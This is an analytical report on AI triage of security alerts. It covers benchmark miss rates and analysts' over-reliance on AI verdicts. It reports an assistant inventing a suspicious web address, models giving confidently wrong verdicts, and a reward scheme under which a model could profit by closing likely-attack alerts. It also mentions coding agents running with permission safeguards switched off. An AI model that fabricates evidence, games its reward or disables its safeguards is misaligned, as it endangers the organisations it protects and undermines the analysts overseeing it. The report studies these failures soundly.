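Many SOCs also use AI in a way that is unlikely to reduce the team's workload much. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of 444 respondents used AI, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. An analyst who consults a chatbot may finish sooner, but the same number of alerts will reach the team. Most SOCs report incident counts, which would not show a saving clearly because they could rise when the team works faster or when it faces more attacks.

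### The work that AI adds

Analysts have to check what an AI tells them because it can be wrong. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* describes the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 respondents. Of these, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives, difficulty spotting new threats, and confident wrong answers. Two thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times.

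How much time AI triage saves depends on how long analysts take to check its reports and how often they have to redo the work. Let *m* be the minutes an analyst needs to investigate an alert by hand, *c* the minutes needed to check the AI's report, and *q* the share of reports that the analyst rejects and redoes. The average time per alert with AI is *c* + *qm*, so the AI saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*m*. If an investigation by hand takes 15 minutes and analysts reject one report in five, checking a report must take less than 12 minutes. If it takes 6 minutes, the average falls to 9 minutes, a saving of 40%.

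The way an assistant presents its results can greatly affect how long analysts take to check them. The first version of the university's assistant gave its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in more than four weeks.

The researchers then made the assistant attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Analysts already attached such screenshots to their own reports, and they could now see where the assistant's results came from without repeating the search. Use began to rise, and analysts used the assistant on 48% of tickets in the last four weeks of the study. The researchers also changed the layout of the assistant's reports during this period, so the screenshots may not account for the whole increase.

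Analysts still added their own screenshots to 51 of the 108 tickets, supplied missing facts by hand on 12 and restarted the investigation on 14. The minutes per ticket also exclude the time the researchers spent building and maintaining the assistant. A SOC that wanted a similar tool would have to do that work itself or pay a supplier to do it.

A team can save time by trusting the AI without checking its work, but its results would then be less accurate. Crowley calls it "a new kind of operational error" when analysts produce results they cannot validate. The SANS AI survey suggests that practitioners want to check the AI's work on some tasks more than others. They are fairly comfortable letting AI classify threats, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert comes from a real attack.

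SOCs also receive more alerts because other departments use AI. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for a developer, may open a command shell, read stored passwords and set up a network tunnel. An intruder might do the same, so detection tools raise alerts. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts and found that AI tools and agents at work had set off roughly 73,000 (0.43%), according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). The monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

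These alerts are still too small a share of the total to cancel out the time AI triage might save. They would also arrive whether or not the SOC used AI triage, so the work they add doesn't count against it. But if their number keeps growing at this rate, a SOC that staffs for current volumes will soon have too few people.

Intezer classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise and 5.8% as real security risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards switched off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, came from attacks. A SOC could remove almost all of this extra work by letting AI close every alert that a coding agent or similar tool sets off. About 94% of those closures would be correct, but the AI would also close every attack alert and about 4,200 alerts about real risks.

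## How often does AI dismiss a real attack?

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, and its AI correctly classifies 95% of attack alerts and 95% of harmless ones. On an average day, the AI escalates about 509 alerts, of which 9.5 come from attacks, and closes the other 9,491. More than 99.99% of those closures are correct, but the AI still closes one in twenty attack alerts, about 180 a year.

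Closure precision, the share of closures that are correct, looks excellent here mainly because attacks are rare. If *b* is again the base rate, and *r* and *f* are the shares of attack and harmless alerts that triage escalates, closure precision is (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *r*)). If the miss rate rose from 5% to 40%, closure precision would fall only from 99.995% to 99.96%, and overall accuracy from 95% to 94.97%.

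Spot checks would not reveal the problem quickly either. In the example, about one closure in 19,000 is wrong, so an analyst who rechecked 100 random closures a day would take six months, on average, to find a wrong one. That is probably one reason miss rates come from tests with known answers and not from working SOCs.

Some tests don't report a miss rate. Wei uses investigations from production SOCs but reports an F1 score instead, which combines the share of attack alerts caught with the share of escalations that were right. The best system scored 0.78 on alerts that needed action, which is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 36%.

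Some studies report miss rates or enough data to calculate them, and those rates range from about 2% to 70%. Off-the-shelf models often dismissed a third or more of the attack alerts. Models did much better when the alert came with the evidence needed to judge it, or when they had been trained on analysts' past verdicts. Some models missed few attacks only because they escalated a great many harmless alerts.

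### One model, five ways to investigate

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to test whether an agent can find the evidence it needs. They replayed four days of logs from a multi-stage attack scenario through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agent starts with a single alert. It can search for related alerts, look up events involving an address or user, count activity, and look for unusual patterns. It must then escalate the alert or close it.

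Every run used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with the same search tools. The five approaches differed only in how they organised the model's work.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts closed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | One pass, with up to three searches | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own verdict | 115 | 51% |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 52% |
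| Self-Consistency | Majority verdict of three ReAct investigations | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it | 158 | 70.2% |

The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from other totals in the paper. The simplest approach did best and processed the least text per alert. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much and missed far more attacks.

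Direct-Prompt's scores imply that it escalated only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts. It was therefore right about 93% of the time, even though it closed two in five attack alerts. A SOC that judged it by accuracy or by the number of false alarms would have rated it highly.

### Why the model closed attack alerts

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations in which no search returned any records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

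When an agent's search returns no records, it can mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour, or that the system never kept the relevant log. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark for investigating hacking campaigns, warns its agents that a lookup with no records "does not establish a false positive", because the original record may be missing from the data they can see.

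In ALERT-BENCH, finding no records was almost worthless as evidence that an alert was harmless. When the agents closed an alert after finding no records, they were right 82% of the time. But 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, so the agents would have done about as well by closing alerts at random. Their habit of closing alerts when they find no records is easy to overlook because most of those closures are correct.

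Empty searches don't explain all the misses. In the other 391, the agent found records and still closed the alert. Alerts that are hard to search for may also be hard to judge. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records more often.

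Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts at the review stage, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 wrong, but most of its new errors were harmless alerts that it escalated. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new records and was judging the same evidence again.

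None of the five approaches required more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, although a wrongful closure usually ends the investigation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. This partly overlaps with the problem of empty searches, because an agent that finds nothing tends to close the alert, but a designer can address it differently, by forbidding closure on too little evidence. AIDA, the researchers' redesigned agent, does roughly that. It missed only 3.1% of the same alerts using the same model, GPT-4.1, so the model was evidently capable of recognising most of these attacks.

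### What the 40% measures

Of the 225 attack alerts, 187 came from a rule that fires when a web server rejects a request as malformed, and another 33 came from a rule for repeated rejections from one source. A rejected request becomes suspicious when the same source has sent hundreds of them, as an intruder does when scanning a server. An agent that fails to find the other requests sees only one, and many analysts would also close that alert.

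A 40% miss rate on these alerts doesn't mean the SOC would miss 40% of attacks. Direct-Prompt escalated 134 alerts from the attack, any of which could have led an analyst to the scan. Only two of the attack alerts came from a later, more damaging stage in which the intruder gained administrator rights.

The sample was also easier than it looks. None of the harmless alerts came from the two web-server rules, so a SOC could have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those rules. GPT-4.1 could not use this shortcut because it judged each alert without any record of which rules had been reliable before. On a real network, broken links and faulty software would probably set off the same rules, so the shortcut would work less well.

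*CT0* (2026) tested a model with even less information, using alerts from the same family of recordings. The task was to rank groups of alerts for a team with time to review a quarter of them. When the model saw only the rule's signature and rough counts, its ranking kept 6.0% of the attack groups. Choosing at random would have kept about 25%, and ranking by the number of alerts kept 42.4%.

### Do newer models miss fewer attacks?

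GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when ALERT-BENCH appeared in October 2026. A month later, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested Gemini 4, a current Google model, and the smaller, older Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. The tests used a simulated company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. A detection stage combined weak signals from many logs into alerts. The model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and devices involved.

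Without triage, analysts would have received 32.7 false positives a day. Flash-lite reduced this to 2.7 and Gemini 4 to 3.3, a cut of about 90% for both models. But they also closed alerts from real attacks. For 59 of the alerts, the model's input included at least one event from a real attack, and flash-lite closed 31 of these (53%) while Gemini 4 closed 21 (36%). No one was trying to deceive the models in these cases, and they closed more real attacks when a simulated attacker planted cover stories.

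The newer model did better, but its 36% is not far below Direct-Prompt's 40%. The two tests used different alerts, so the figures don't measure progress between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 4, but they do suggest that the problem ALERT-BENCH found isn't limited to old models. Gemini 4 ran at a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might have helped. Neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from its evidence, so the models erred by judging real evidence of an attack harmless, not by inventing facts.

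The detection stage in the study found 39 attacks. Triage by Gemini 4 left 12 of them with no alert in the queue, and triage by flash-lite left 17. This count is more useful than the miss rate on alerts, because an attack can still reach an analyst if one of its alerts remains.

The number of attacks lost in triage depends heavily on the stages before the model. In a second design, the detection stage raised alerts on every account and machine linked to an attack, and fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but at least one other alert remained for every detected attack. This result was favourable because only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. In three new periods, the model closed every alert for four of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

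### When the evidence comes with the alert

Off-the-shelf models have done far better when they didn't have to look for the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested models on 135 network alerts in a benchmark called SIABench. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 packets of the relevant traffic, which the model could examine with standard analysis tools.

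| Model | Attack alerts caught, first set | Attack alerts caught, second set | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 80 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 46 of 80 |

GPT-5 missed three of 55 attack alerts, or about 5%. With so few alerts, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 15%. The weakest model missed only eight, but it escalated 34 harmless alerts, so the stronger models were mostly better at recognising harmless alerts.

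These alerts were probably much easier than those in a normal queue. The attacks included password guessing, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, and botnet activity, all of which tend to leave obvious traces in a recording. The researchers also took harmless and malicious traffic from different recordings, or separated them by time, so a file often contained only one kind. Judging these files would not require the local knowledge needed to settle the tunnel alerts at the university SOC.

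Still, SIABench suggests that models can recognise scanning when they are given the evidence. On its separate set of investigation questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got every reconnaissance question right and GPT-5 got 90% right. GPT-4.1 often closed alerts about the same kind of activity in ALERT-BENCH, where it had to find the traffic first. Even with the evidence supplied, the best model answered all the questions correctly in only 8 of SIABench's 25 longer investigations.

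An agent that searches for evidence on its own can also have a low miss rate. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, which they created by replaying attacks and suspicious-looking but legitimate activity in cloud accounts. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) but escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases (26.6%). Engineers had checked that the evidence in each case was available, which a real SOC can't guarantee.

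The agent handled thin evidence in nearly the opposite way to GPT-4.1. For alerts about malicious files, where the logs showed little of what happened on the machine, it closed fewer than half of the harmless cases but caught 96% of the attacks. The designer largely determines whether a system closes or escalates an alert when evidence is missing.

The same paper reports that second-tier analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly close 70–80% of harmless alerts. If accurate, these figures would supply the human miss rate that other studies lack. But the paper attributes them only to operational data from SOCs and describes no sample or method, so they are weak support for the idea that the agent outperforms people.

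At the other extreme, a model may have only the alert's text. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 178 alerts from a laboratory network, 104 of them from simulated attacks. Olmo 3 missed only 3.85% of the attack alerts but flagged 90.5% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner missed 44.2% of the attack alerts and flagged 10.8% of the harmless ones. The models' readiness to call an alert an attack varied at least as much as their ability to tell attacks from harmless activity.

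GPT-4.1 missed between 40% and 70% of real attacks in ALERT-BENCH. The same version missed 29.8% here, while flagging 29.7% of the harmless alerts. A miss rate therefore depends on the whole system and the particular set of alerts, so a supplier that quotes one for a model alone has left out most of what determines it.

### Training on analysts' verdicts

The largest test on real alerts comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model on 388,336 detections from Windows computers, which analysts at a large SOC had labelled malicious or benign. The model learnt to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and training rewarded it for matching the analysts' labels.

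A triage system also needs to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, so that it closes only the safest cases. The classifier's own confidence didn't help. Its written reasoning had already stated the conclusion before it gave the verdict, so its confidence was almost total whether the verdict was right or wrong. The researchers trained a second model, the calibrator, to estimate the chance that a verdict was correct from the alert, the reasoning and the verdict itself. When they used an untrained model instead, it gave correct and incorrect verdicts such similar scores that no threshold could identify a group of cases that was safe to close.

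SOC analysts said they would be comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed detections were benign. On two weeks of data, the researchers found a confidence threshold that met this target and closed 80% of the benign detections. When they applied the same threshold to the following week, only 90.8% of the closed detections were benign, and the system closed only 64.8% of the benign detections. A SOC that never updated its threshold would soon have been closing several times as many malicious detections as it had agreed to accept.

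The paper doesn't state the miss rate for automatic closure, but its other results allow an estimate. About 61% of the detections in a sample of the test set were malicious. If that holds for the whole set, the system wrongly closed about 4% of the malicious detections.

General-purpose models that had not been trained for the same task did much worse. On 1,000 of the test detections, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 31% of the malicious ones, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 51%. Newer models have since replaced these, and CrowdStrike has an interest in showing that its own data matter. But Opus 4.6 still missed 53% of the malicious detections, even though it was far more capable than the small model CrowdStrike trained. Like GPT-4.1, it seldom called a harmless alert malicious. General ability is evidently not enough for a model to match a particular SOC's threshold for calling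 an alert malicious.

Much of what the model learned in training may have been fairly simple. In an early experiment, the researchers used software to rewrite the model's instructions to maximise accuracy, without otherwise training it. The result was close to a checklist, with rules such as calling a program benign if it was common enough. It reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the fully trained model on the same two weeks of data. The researchers rejected the checklist because it was brittle and its explanations did not help analysts.

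Older methods that need less computing power can use such patterns too. Rieger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their laboratory alerts, and it caught 89% of the attacks while flagging 13.5% of the harmless alerts, a better balance than any of the eight language models achieved. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system, already in commercial use, that groups alerts by the commands that triggered them. The system removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

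Training on past verdicts works best when new attacks resemble old ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a test of a small model trained without examples of ten attack types. The model dismissed 11% of alerts from familiar attacks and 36% from the ten unfamiliar types. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the 36% figure to between 43% and 86% across six runs.

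The reward may explain the increase. A model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. If *p* is the chance that the alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing earns more when *p* is below 0.4, so a model that maximised its average reward would close an alert that it estimated had a one-in-three chance of being an attack. The study couldn't confirm that the models had learnt to do this, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

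When a model repeats an analyst's mistake, these tests count its answer as correct. CrowdStrike's estimated 4% therefore leaves out every attack that both the analyst and the model got wrong.

### Why low miss rates may not carry over

Every test so far used a set in which attacks were far more common than in a real queue.

| Test and model | Attacks in the set | Evidence | Miss rate | Harmless alerts left open |
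|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 (Direct-Prompt) | 18% | Agent searches | 40% | 0.1% |
| *Dynamic Reasoning*, Gemini 4 | About half | Events and background supplied | 36% | About 10% |
| Rieger and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 58% | Alert text only | 30% | 30% |
| Khanna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 61% | Detection record | 53% | 3% |
| Khanna and colleagues, trained system | About 61% | Detection record | About 4% | 35% |
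| Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 | 41% | Traffic recording supplied | 5% | 0% |
| Begimher and colleagues, Amazon's agent | 60% | Agent searches | 3% | 27% |

If an AI judges each alert separately, making attacks rarer does not by itself change its miss rate. But it does mean more false alarms for each real attack, and the SOC may not be able to investigate them all. In the opening example, with 9,990 harmless alerts a day, Amazon's agent would escalate about 2,660 of them to catch nearly all of the ten attack alerts. CrowdStrike's system would leave about 3,500 open. A team that could investigate only 500 would have to make either system close more alerts, which would probably raise that system's miss rate.

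GPT-5 looks like an exception, since it left none of the 80 harmless alerts in SIABench open. With so few alerts, a system that wrongly escalates nearly 4% of harmless ones could get all 80 right by luck. At that rate, the SOC in the example would receive up to 370 false alarms a day, which it might manage. The SOC would also have to supply the deciding evidence with every alert, and for many alerts nobody knows in advance which evidence that is.

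The base rate also changes what a closure target means. CrowdStrike's system closed about 4% of malicious detections, which put it well below its 98% target because most detections in its test were malicious. In the example, where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, a system could close every attack alert and still exceed 98%. A SOC that adopts such a target without checking its own base rate may set no limit on missed attacks.

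## Do analysts catch what the AI misses?

Analysts catch some of the attacks that an AI wrongly dismisses, but far fewer when they can see its verdict. The best evidence comes from Bono's trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for a control group working without the agent.

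### The planted errors in the Microsoft trial

Bono planted the errors by reversing some of the agent's verdicts, which had all been correct. This produced ten false "not malicious" verdicts and five false "malicious" ones. He gave each false "not malicious" verdict the kind of reasons the agent gives for harmless mail. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with reasons the agent had written for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Bono checked that nothing in the borrowed reasons obviously conflicted with the email.

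Each analyst saw only one of each kind, so the main result is based on 56 judgements in the group that saw the verdicts and 52 in the control group. The percentages correspond to about 26 missed attacks in the first group and nine in the control group. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.001), but by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

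| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Saw the verdict | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Not malicious", false | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| "Malicious", correct | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% | 0.37 |
| "Not malicious", correct | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| "Malicious", false | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |

The control group missed about the same share of attacks in the first two rows, so the emails with planted errors were not unusually hard. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict also raised far fewer false alarms on harmless emails. The verdict seems to have made them less willing to call those emails malicious without making them much worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

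That response was reasonable under the trial's conditions. The trial told these analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct, and in each set 19 of the 20 were. The trial gave four points for correctly classifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. At the error rates in the table, analysts who saw the verdicts would earn about 18.5 points on those 20 emails, and the control group would earn 15.7. The control group would score higher only if catching an attack were worth more than about 14 times as much as correctly closing a harmless email, though many SOCs would probably value it more highly than that.

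The groups did not differ significantly on false "malicious" verdicts, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's warnings. The evidence for this is fairly weak. With so few judgements, the trial could easily have missed a 15-point difference. The control group also called these five emails malicious nearly half the time, so the emails evidently looked suspicious even without the agent.

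Some of the 29-point gap may also come from the order of the emails, because only the control group saw them in random order. Analysts who saw the verdicts found the planted miss somewhere in a run of 20 emails that the agent had marked harmless, where they may have stopped expecting an attack. The blind group saw the same order without any verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report them by type of email.

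Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Bono planted them on emails that the agent had classified correctly, whereas real misses are emails that deceived the agent. If the same features deceive people, analysts working without the agent would miss more than 17% of those emails.

### Is it worth reading what the agent closes?

The agent's miss rate on the trial's sets was 20%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The consequences of these misses depend on what happens to the emails the agent closes.

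| Treatment of closed emails | Attacks lost among closures | Attacks lost in total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody reads them | 20% | 30% |
| Analysts read them and see the verdict | 9% | 19% |
| Analysts read them as the control group did | 3% | 13% |

The middle column is the agent's 20% miss rate multiplied by the share of those attacks that analysts would also miss. The last column adds the attacks that the agent flags correctly but an analyst then dismisses, which is 12% of the other 80%. For comparison, the control group missed about 21% of all malicious emails. Bono estimates that if the agent missed 20% of attacks and nobody reviewed its closures, analysts with the agent would catch 4 percentage points fewer attacks than the control group, after adjusting for experience. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.50), but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

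Bono concludes that SOCs should let the agent close emails without review, because analysts mostly agree with its "not malicious" verdicts. One could equally conclude that reviewers should judge each email before seeing the verdict, since the control group, which did not see the verdicts, caught most of the attacks that the other group accepted as harmless.

The number of false alarms that review would produce supports Bono's conclusion. Suppose users report 1,000 emails, of which 12% are malicious. The agent misses 20% of the attacks, and a fifth of its warnings are false. It closes 880 emails, 24 of them malicious. Analysts who read all 880 without seeing the agent's verdict would catch about 20 of the 24 but raise about 300 false alarms. If they saw the verdict, they would catch about 13 and raise 120 false alarms.

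However, Bono goes too far in calling the protective benefit of review minimal. Even analysts who saw the false verdict caught 54% of the attacks, which would cut the losses among closed emails by more than half. The 3% in the table is probably a best case, though, because an analyst handed a pile of closed emails will guess the agent's verdict even if the screen hides it.

### What disagreements in a working SOC show

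In the field study by Banstola and colleagues, the university's analysts seemed quite willing to overrule their AI assistant. On seven of 108 tickets, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant. It reported finding a malware sample on the computer, but the alert's reference notes had named that malware only as an example. The other six were judgement calls. In four, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no need for further action.

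Analysts also noticed when the assistant invented evidence. On one ticket it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. The researchers take such cases as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant.

None of this shows that analysts would catch a false closure, because in every outright disagreement the assistant called the ticket malicious and the analyst called it benign. The assistant called 38 tickets benign, and the study's counts imply that analysts closed them all as benign. The assistant may have been right every time, or the analysts may have accepted its mistakes. The study can't show which happened because, as the researchers acknowledge, the analysts had read the assistant's reasoning and were not judging it independently.

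There may also have been no false closures to catch. If one ticket in 100 came from an attack and the assistant missed 40% of attacks, 108 tickets would contain fewer than one missed attack on average. A SOC could watch its analysts correct an AI for months without learning whether they would notice an attack it had dismissed.

Analysts made the assistant's verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on only two. Local knowledge justified many of these changes, as with the students' tunnels. But this kind of human review mostly removes false alarms, and a SOC that wants it to catch missed attacks needs separate evidence that it does.

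A false warning is also easier to check than a false closure. A warning usually points to something specific that the analyst can look up, such as a file or an address. A "benign" verdict is often based on finding nothing, so the analyst may have to repeat the investigation to check it. The screenshots that made analysts trust the university's assistant don't remove this problem, because a screenshot of an empty search shows that the assistant ran the search but not whether it searched for the right thing.

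### Do explanations help people notice errors?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much. But explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on alerts about attacks on drones. The researchers gave 57 people with some experience of AI the same 20 alerts, six of which the AI got wrong. They recorded each person's decision before and after using one of three displays. One display showed only the AI's verdict. The other two drew on the same explanatory evidence, one through a dashboard and the other through a chatbot.

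| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first decisions kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved people's accuracy overall, but also made them much more likely to change a correct decision to a wrong one. The AI was right on 70% of the alerts, so accepting every verdict would have worked about as well as the two groups with explanations did. Those groups apparently gained mainly by agreeing with the AI more often. The results combine all of the AI's errors, so they don't show whether people were worse at spotting false closures than false warnings.

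Confident wording can also be persuasive. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had non-experts judge emails and network traffic with help from a chatbot. In the email task, firm wording nearly quintupled the odds that participants followed the chatbot's advice, and they were more likely to accept firmly worded answers even when those answers were wrong. Across both tasks, participants switched from a wrong answer to the chatbot's correct one 28 times, and from a correct answer to its wrong one eight times. The chatbot therefore helped more often than it hurt, but that depends on how often the AI is wrong.

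The format of an explanation may matter as much as its content. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four formats on simulated alerts with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. People worked fastest with short written reasons but were right only 71% of the time, and novices tended to trust the reasons too readily. Accuracy was 82% when people saw a confidence bar first and could open the reasons beneath it. The study is small, its author works for a security vendor, and it doesn't report separately how people did when the AI was wrong.

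An assistant can also supply evidence without recommending an answer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that selects information about an alert and shows what counts for and against each possible classification. In a test with 13 non-experts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1% and reduced the time per alert by 24%. The comparison was with people working unaided, so it doesn't show that leaving out the recommendation caused the improvement.

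### Are experienced analysts less prone to automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. These workers had little reason to be careful. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

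Two experiments outside security also suggest that training helps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public when identifying military targets. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold, then saw an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 46% in the Microsoft trial, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right.

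Professional experience did not make the analysts in the Microsoft trial immune. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, since a missed email only lost them points and didn't harm an employer. But an analyst at work also has a queue to clear, and disagreeing with a closure takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer errors.

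A more accurate AI may make people less likely to catch its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better triage agent would still miss fewer attacks, but a SOC can't assume that its analysts will keep catching the same share of those misses as the agent improves.

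*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Over-reliance on AI received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Interviewees blamed time pressure, fatigue and growing familiarity, among other causes. One SOC manager said people find that the AI works well, skip a review because it is easier, "and then they skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check an AI's output themselves.

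Some SOCs use AI in ways that don't encourage this. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) covers a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Most were about routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data or editing text. Those analysts chose when to consult the AI, whereas a triage agent gives a verdict on every alert it handles.

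### Do analysts lose the skills they need to check?

An analyst who rarely investigates an alert by hand may become worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces this worry to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI triage erodes the skills of SOC analysts. The closest evidence is a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of AI's introduction. The report doesn't specify whether this means percentage points, and one clinical study can't establish how quickly security analysts would lose their skills.

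Some evidence points the other way. In Tariq and colleagues' email task, people who started with the chatbot continued to improve when they later worked alone. But the session lasted about half an hour, so participants could learn a few signs of phishing but had far too little time to lose a skill. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made preparing new staff much faster.

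The risk is probably greatest for people who never learn to triage alerts without AI. The analysts who used the university's assistant had all worked there for at least six months. They had learnt what was normal on the network by investigating tickets by hand, and they used that knowledge to correct the assistant. Near the end of the study, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant). A student who starts with the assistant may finish tickets just as quickly but learn less about the network.

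### When closures become training labels

Triage systems that learn from past decisions can learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. If an AI wrongly closes an attack alert and nobody checks it, the alert stays on record as harmless. A later model trained on that record will learn to close similar alerts, and its closures may then become training examples too.

Human review corrects some wrong labels but not all of them. Based on figures from the Microsoft trial, if an agent misses 20% of attacks, 9% of all attacks would still be wrongly labelled even if an analyst read every closure while seeing the agent's verdict. Those labels could do more harm than unread closures, because the record would show that a person had confirmed them.

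The records may also omit how uncertain a decision was. The university's analysts often filed the assistant's text word for word, so a model trained on those reports would learn from another model's writing. On 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain before filing the report. They often had good reasons in the case at hand, but the report would give a later model only a confident conclusion.

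The same process could affect which evidence analysts consult. ContextBuddy, Singh and colleagues' assistant, learns from earlier investigations which information to suggest for a new alert. The researchers trained it on simulated analysts but intend it to learn from real ones, including from records of their sessions with AI assistants. If analysts stop opening a particular log because their AI never mentions it, ContextBuddy could learn not to suggest that log either.

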